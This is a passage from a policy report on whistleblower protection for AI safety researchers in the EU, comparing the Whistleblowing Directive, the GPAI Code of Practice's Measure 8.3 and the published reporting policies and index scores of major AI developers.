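Opponents can fairly reply that "the general interest" is too vague for a rule that carries penalties. Employers should be able to tell in advance which complaints create legal duties, and even a long list of laws gives them something to check. But the list is less certain than it looks, since there has been much argument over whether the Directive already covered the AI Act before August 2026. A ground like Ireland's, limited to danger to health or safety, would be much more precise than France's and still cover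 the worst AI risks.

Overload is a more practical worry. One NEIWA member described people deliberately overwhelming internal handlers with repetitive reports, and another wanted to deny protection to reports without enough evidence to support a reasonable suspicion. Overload looks unlikely from the available data, because the hotlines NAVEX covers already take complaints of every kind and European organisations still receive few reports for their size. An AI safety team could be an exception, since its members routinely form opinions about risk.

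For AI developers, the hardest objection to answer is that reasonable experts disagree about how much risk is acceptable, and a company has to be able to decide. If 30 researchers object to a limit and every objection counts as a protected report, the company may face a presumption of retaliation whenever it reorganises the team. Some of the researchers could also go to the press after losing the argument and claim legal protection.

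California's wording deals with part of this, because "specific and substantial danger" excludes a general feeling that the company is moving too fast. A wider Directive could go further by protecting risk concerns only when people report them internally or to an authority, and keeping the stricter conditions for going public. The company could still reject the warning, but it could not punish the person who gave it. That seems a modest restriction when the possible harm is mass death. In cases like 1.7 against 1.2, a court would still have to decide whether the researcher's fear was reasonable, probably with the help of experts who disagree.

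### The proposals in the Commission's evaluation

Article 27(3) of the Directive requires the Commission to carry out the current evaluation and to consider extending the Directive's scope to further EU laws or areas. It specifically mentions workers' health and safety and working conditions, but not technology. Nowers and Terracol report that the Commission received 74 submissions to its first call for evidence, more than half of them from individual whistleblowers. A public questionnaire followed from January to April 2026.

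Most of the proposals on scope would not change how the Directive treats the three AI cases. NEIWA recommends a broader minimum standard covering "serious wrongdoing", by which it means more areas of EU law plus breaches of national law. The remarks that six of its members made on scope also concern kinds of lawbreaking, such as fraud and corruption. The EESC found that those who thought the scope too narrow were particularly concerned about social and workplace issues.

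The *Consultation Response* from the European Pirate Party, which has little influence in Brussels, goes further. It asks the Commission to amend Article 2 to explicitly cover harms from AI systems outside the AI Act's scope. It mentions systems below the Act's risk thresholds, and the staff's small model is one of these. It also criticises the Directive for basing protection on whether conduct is illegal rather than on whether it harms the public interest. Its examples are mostly about surveillance, discrimination and content moderation, so it is unclear whether it was written with catastrophic risks in mind. It also overstates the gap when it claims that the Directive does not cover harms from AI systems, since product safety and data protection law already cover some of them.

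Nowers and Terracol accept that the Directive's limited scope is a real gap, but think reopening the Directive is too risky. This is a difficult trade-off for AI staff, because a revision might add danger as a ground for reporting but also exempt companies with fewer than 250 workers from having a reporting channel.

The Commission has not yet published its conclusions, and the findings of the supporting study were still preliminary in late November, according to Slovenia's Komisija za preprečevanje korupcije. Even if the Commission's report is favourable, any resulting protection would take a long time to reach a researcher in Berlin. The original Directive took 44 months from the Commission's proposal to the first deadline for national laws. At that pace, a proposal made in January 2027 would lead to a first deadline in September 2030. Germany could amend its own act much sooner to protect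 people who report dangers that break no law, since Article 2(2) of the Directive already allows it.

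## What AI developers have put in place

Developers that signed the safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice have made a promise about warnings from staff, and it covers more than breaches of law. The promise is part of Commitment 8, on who manages systemic risk inside a company. Measure 8.1 divides the responsibility among directors and executives, Measure 8.2 gives them staff, money, information and computing power, and Measure 8.3 covers culture.

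### Measure 8.3 on risk culture

Under Measure 8.3, signatories "will promote a healthy risk culture" and make sure that the people responsible for systemic risk take a balanced approach to it. The text, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, gives seven examples of signs of such a culture. Four of them bear directly on whistleblowing:

- Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns about systemic risks and know where to do so.
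- Staff use the internal channels, and the company acts appropriately on their reports.
- The company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year and makes it easy to find, for example by publishing it online.
- The company does not retaliate against people who give authorities information about systemic risks that they reasonably believe to be true.

These examples concern systemic risk, whether or not anyone has broken a rule. The last example could therefore cover a researcher who warned the AI Office about a lawful but dangerous model, even if the Directive did not protect her. But it mentions reports to authorities, not to the employer, so it may not help a researcher who warns only her own company.

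The examples are also joined by "and/or", so a signatory can miss one and still argue that its culture is healthy. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), the measure does not change any duties under the Directive, the national laws or Article 87 of the AI Act.

*Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report the European Commission published in October 2026, explains how to interpret the commitment. It sets implementation priorities for all three measures but concentrates on Measure 8.1, which it describes as most in need of clarification, and includes a detailed checklist only for that measure.

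Measure 8.1 could still help whistleblowers. The Code presumes that a larger signatory meets it if, among other things, the signatory assigns oversight of systemic risk to a board committee or independent body, and monitoring of that risk to an executive who does not also run research or product development. This is a clearer test of independence than the Directive sets for people who handle reports. The committee and the executive would be obvious recipients for a report about a model, but the Code does not require the internal channel to send reports to them.

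The European Commission lists 21 signatories of the Code, including Amazon, IBM, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, in addition to xAI, which accepted only the safety and security chapter. The Commission's *General FAQ* says this chapter is optional for providers that neither have nor plan a model with systemic risk, so some of the smaller signatories may not have accepted that chapter's Measure 8.3. Meta refused to sign the Code. TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook* reports that Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, explained the refusal by writing that the Code created legal uncertainties and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act".

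### OpenAI: one policy, two procedures

OpenAI was the first leading developer to publish its reporting policy, in October 2024. In January 2026 it replaced the original three-page policy with the 13-page *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026).

OpenAI staff can report either misconduct, which includes violations of law or company policy, or an "AI Safety Concern". The second category covers any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, third parties or society. Examples include weak mitigations, gaps in testing and departures from the company's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. The safety researcher from the earlier example could report under this category without identifying a breach.

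OpenAI's procedure for misconduct reports is much firmer than its procedure for safety concerns. OpenAI aims to acknowledge misconduct reports within two business days, checks for conflicts of interest before assigning an investigator, and normally gives an update within 30 days. The section on safety concerns includes none of these steps. For safety concerns, the Compliance team consults experts and assesses whether the right people are making the decision, or have made it, with enough information. It may then close the matter or pass it to senior leadership, the internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI writes that this review is "not considered a formal investigation". It promises to tell the employee when the review ends, but sets no deadline.

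There is a reasonable case for a separate procedure, since many safety concerns are disagreements rather than accusations. But Compliance could close the complaint about setting the limit at 2 rather than 1.2 after finding that the right managers had approved the limit, without deciding whether it was safe. A warning about a release two weeks away also needs a deadline more than most misconduct reports do. An employee who suspects a breach of the AI Act should therefore report it explicitly as misconduct, which includes violations of AI safety law.

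Compliance decides whether a concern goes to the board committee. The Safety Advisory Group is not a complete safeguard either, because OpenAI's leadership can override it, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly assessment of AI developers by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute.

Staff can report anonymously through the Integrity Line, which also lets Compliance ask them questions without learning who they are. An appendix for the EU makes Compliance the impartial handler of reports, requires a whistleblower's consent before anyone outside the authorised staff learns their identity, and offers meetings on request. It also protects everyone listed in Article 4 of the Directive. The terms for Ireland also cover reports of actions that endanger health or safety. There are no terms for France, although French law also protects some warnings about dangers that break no law.

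The appendix could mislead an employee into going public without statutory protection. It suggests that the law may protect a public disclosure after an unsuccessful report "internally and/or to a competent authority", but under the Directive an internal report alone is not enough unless an exception applies. The appendix also describes the exception for imminent danger in terms of a "concern", whereas the Directive requires a breach.

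AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) compares the new policy with 13 recommendations AIWI had made on the old one. AIWI based its review of the old policy on the Directive and Transparency International's principles, with help from outside experts including Wim Vandekerckhove of the ISO 37002 working group. In a preliminary assessment, AIWI found that OpenAI had at least partly addressed eight of the 13 recommendations, including three of the five it considered critical. It still found no appeal procedure, no direct route to the board's safety committee and no commitment to measure how well the system works. It also found it unclear how independent Compliance is from the legal team, human resources and executives.

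AIWI had sent its findings to OpenAI, which replied that it was already revising the policy, so the improvements are weak evidence that AIWI's pressure worked. California's SB 53 may have had more influence, since the policy refers to it directly.

### Anthropic: a public policy for its safety framework

Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025. It covers suspected violations of the company's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to Anthropic's president if they are about that officer. Staff can report anonymously through NAVEX. Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute that a February 2026 update added more channels and a way to ask informally about a possible violation.

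The arrangement relies heavily on executives. The officer responsible for the framework receives complaints that the company has broken it, and another senior manager serves as the substitute. Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose outside trustees can appoint directors, but neither AIWI nor the Future of Life Institute describes a direct route from this channel to the trust. The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic 0 out of 10 for a separate channel for reports about executives or directors. A route to the trustees would be worth adding, particularly for reports about a release that executives want.

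A reporting policy tied to a safety framework also covers less when the company weakens the framework. The Future of Life Institute criticises Anthropic for replacing a commitment to pause unilaterally with one that depends partly on competitors. An employee could once have reported a failure to pause as a violation, but it may not count as one under the new wording.

Anthropic has a second, internal policy on violations of law, company policies and other standards. This policy is probably the more important of the two for staff in Dublin or Munich because the Directive concerns breaches of law. Anthropic has not published it, so outsiders cannot check whether the company promises to meet the Directive's deadlines.

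AIWI credits Anthropic with being the first leading developer to commit publicly to monitoring and reviewing its reporting system. Publishing the results would be a bigger step.

### Companies that have not published a policy

Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy. Google's code of conduct tells staff where they can raise concerns and forbids retaliation, and both provisions also cover the wider workforce. In the 2026 survey for the *AI Safety Index*, Google DeepMind said only that nothing had changed since the previous survey, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025).

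Asked in the survey why its policy was private, Meta replied that the policy was available to all its personnel and that its public code of conduct summarised it. That doesn't explain why outsiders may not read the policy itself. Meta is also developing a protocol for reports of catastrophic danger or of violations of its safety framework. Staff will be able to report anonymously, but every report will ultimately go to an internal governance team, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. Unless Meta adds an exception, the Chief AI Officer will receive even reports about their own conduct.

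Mistral AI states that it has a formal whistleblower policy and an anonymous channel through which "users" can report problems or suspected fraud. The policy is not public, but the company is large enough that the law requires it to have an internal channel. A freelance tester cannot tell whether she is allowed to use it. Neither Mistral nor xAI returned the survey. xAI has said that its employees can raise concerns about imminent threats to public safety with government agencies, but this may not cover dangers that develop more slowly.

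Secrecy seems hard to justify, because describing who reads reports and how quickly they must answer should not reveal trade secrets. The Future of Life Institute points out that Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens are much more open about their whistleblowing systems, and that such companies publish annual whistleblowing statistics.

### The policies compared

For the Summer 2026 edition of its index, the Future of Life Institute scored nine companies' whistleblowing policies on 29 criteria, each from 0 to 10. It took the criteria from ISO 37002, the Directive and International Chamber of Commerce guidelines, and added some on AI safety. It used public documents and survey answers available by 3 June 2026, and gave a zero where it had no information.

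The table shows how the six companies that matter most in Europe do on six tests. The number in each cell is the institute's score for whichever of its 29 points is closest to the test. "Not published" means that the company has not made its policy on that point public, although it may have told the institute about it in a survey.

| Company | Impartial handler | Acknowledgment in seven days | Feedback in three months | Confidentiality | External routes explained | Risk concerns covered |
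| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Compliance team; 3 | Two business days for misconduct, no deadline for safety concerns; 10 | 30 days for misconduct, no deadline for safety concerns; 10 | Yes, with consent rules in the EU; 10 | Yes; 10 | Yes; 10 |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Officer; 5 | Not published; 0 | Not published; 0 | Yes; 10 | Yes; 10 | Public policy covers only framework violations; 10 |
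| Google DeepMind | Not published; 8 | Not published; 0 | Not published; 2 | Not published; 8 | Not published; 10 | Not published; 10 |
| Meta | Not published; 3 | Not published; 0 | Not published; 0 | Planned for AI reports; 10 | Not published; 8 | Protocol in development; 10 |
| Mistral AI | Not published; 0 | Not published; 0 | Not published; 0 | Not published; 0 | Not published; 0 | Not published; 0 |
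| xAI | Not published; 3 | Not published; 0 | Not published; 0 | Not published; 4 | Brief statement on government agencies; 3 | Not published; 0 |

Across all 29 points, Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google DeepMind 5.6, OpenAI 5.4, Meta 4.7, xAI 1.0 and Mistral 0.5. The gaps between the top three are too small to mean much. Google DeepMind's average relies heavily on survey answers that outsiders cannot compare with a published policy, and the institute acknowledges it cannot verify what companies tell it.

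Some of OpenAI's scores look wrong. It got 0 for anonymous two-way reporting, although its policy describes this. Correcting that score would raise its average by about a quarter of a point. Its two perfect scores for deadlines are fair only for reports of misconduct, and scoring both as zero for a safety concern would lower the average by about 0.8. It also got 10 for having a separate channel for reports about executives, although AIWI could not find one in the policy.

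The scores mainly show what an employee or outsider can find out in advance, so a zero for missing information does not mean that a company breaks the law. All nine companies scored zero for rules on keeping and deleting records, but any of them with a channel under the Directive must keep records anyway. A seven-day deadline in national law also applies whether or not the company mentions it.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta answered the survey's detailed questions on whistleblowing this year. All three said their policies cover credible safety concerns that may not violate any specific policy, including scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. Under their stated policies, these channels accept the kind of report that the Directive may leave out. This is the survey's most encouraging result, although Anthropic's and Meta's answers depend at least partly on policies that outsiders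 cannot read.

Their answers on technical expertise are less convincing. All three said that the people who handle reports can engage outside experts without approval. But on a later question about how handlers get technical help, none selected a budget for hiring outside AI experts without management approval, or a standing agreement with independent consultants. All three relied on the company's own AI experts, with safeguards for confidentiality. If a complaint is about a biological test, those experts could easily be the people who designed it.

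### Track records and the views of insiders

A good policy is little use to staff who expect punishment, so the Future of Life Institute also collected evidence on how companies treat people who speak up. A panel of independent experts graded each company's overall governance and accountability, which covers company structure as well as whistleblowing. Anthropic got a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C- and Meta a D+, while xAI and Mistral failed.

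Reviewers marked Meta down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former director who had written a memoir. At OpenAI, they pointed to the dismissal of an executive who had opposed a planned erotica feature in ChatGPT. OpenAI said it dismissed the executive for sexual discrimination. A former DeepMind engineer has told a British tribunal that Google dismissed him for protesting against its military work, which Google disputes. The institute found no publicly reported retaliation at Anthropic since summer 2025 and none at all at Mistral.

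Little of this evidence concerns a safety researcher who used an internal channel to report a dangerous model. A company with no reported cases may treat its critics well, or it may be that nobody there has dared to complain. Reviewers disagreed about how much credit to give such companies.

AIWI surveyed people inside leading AI companies in 2025. Its article on the AI Office's tool quotes two of them but gives no sample size or percentages. One wanted a dedicated channel where it was certain that sharing information was authorised and appropriate. The other thought such a channel would make whistleblowing a more normal part of work. AIWI says on its campaign page that it has evidence that many AI employees do not know, understand or trust their employers' policies. These comments make the problem plausible but do not show how common it is.

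In July 2025 AIWI began a campaign called Publish Your Policies, with more than 35 signatories, including former employees of AI companies, lawyers and academics. It asks companies to publish their policies first, and then figures on how staff use the channels and what happens to reports. According to AIWI, four of six major developers had not published their policies by December 2025: Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and xAI. The Summer 2026 index found no full public policy at any of them. Drew suggested in *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* that the updates by OpenAI and Anthropic could put pressure on other companies, but so far the updates have had little visible effect on these four.

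AIWI also advises insiders to get independent legal advice before making a serious internal report. It cites a figure that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the US Securities and Exchange Commission involved people who had first reported internally. But 75% of successful cases there in 2021 also began with an internal report. The two figures cover different groups, so they cannot show how much an internal report adds to the risk of retaliation. The advice is still sensible for a researcher whose concern may not involve a breach.

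Companies could collect much better evidence themselves. The Future of Life Institute suggests an anonymous survey, with a target of at least 70% of staff agreeing that they can raise safety concerns without fear, and Measure 8.3 gives a similar survey as an example. Yet all nine companies scored zero for regularly measuring how well their reporting systems work.
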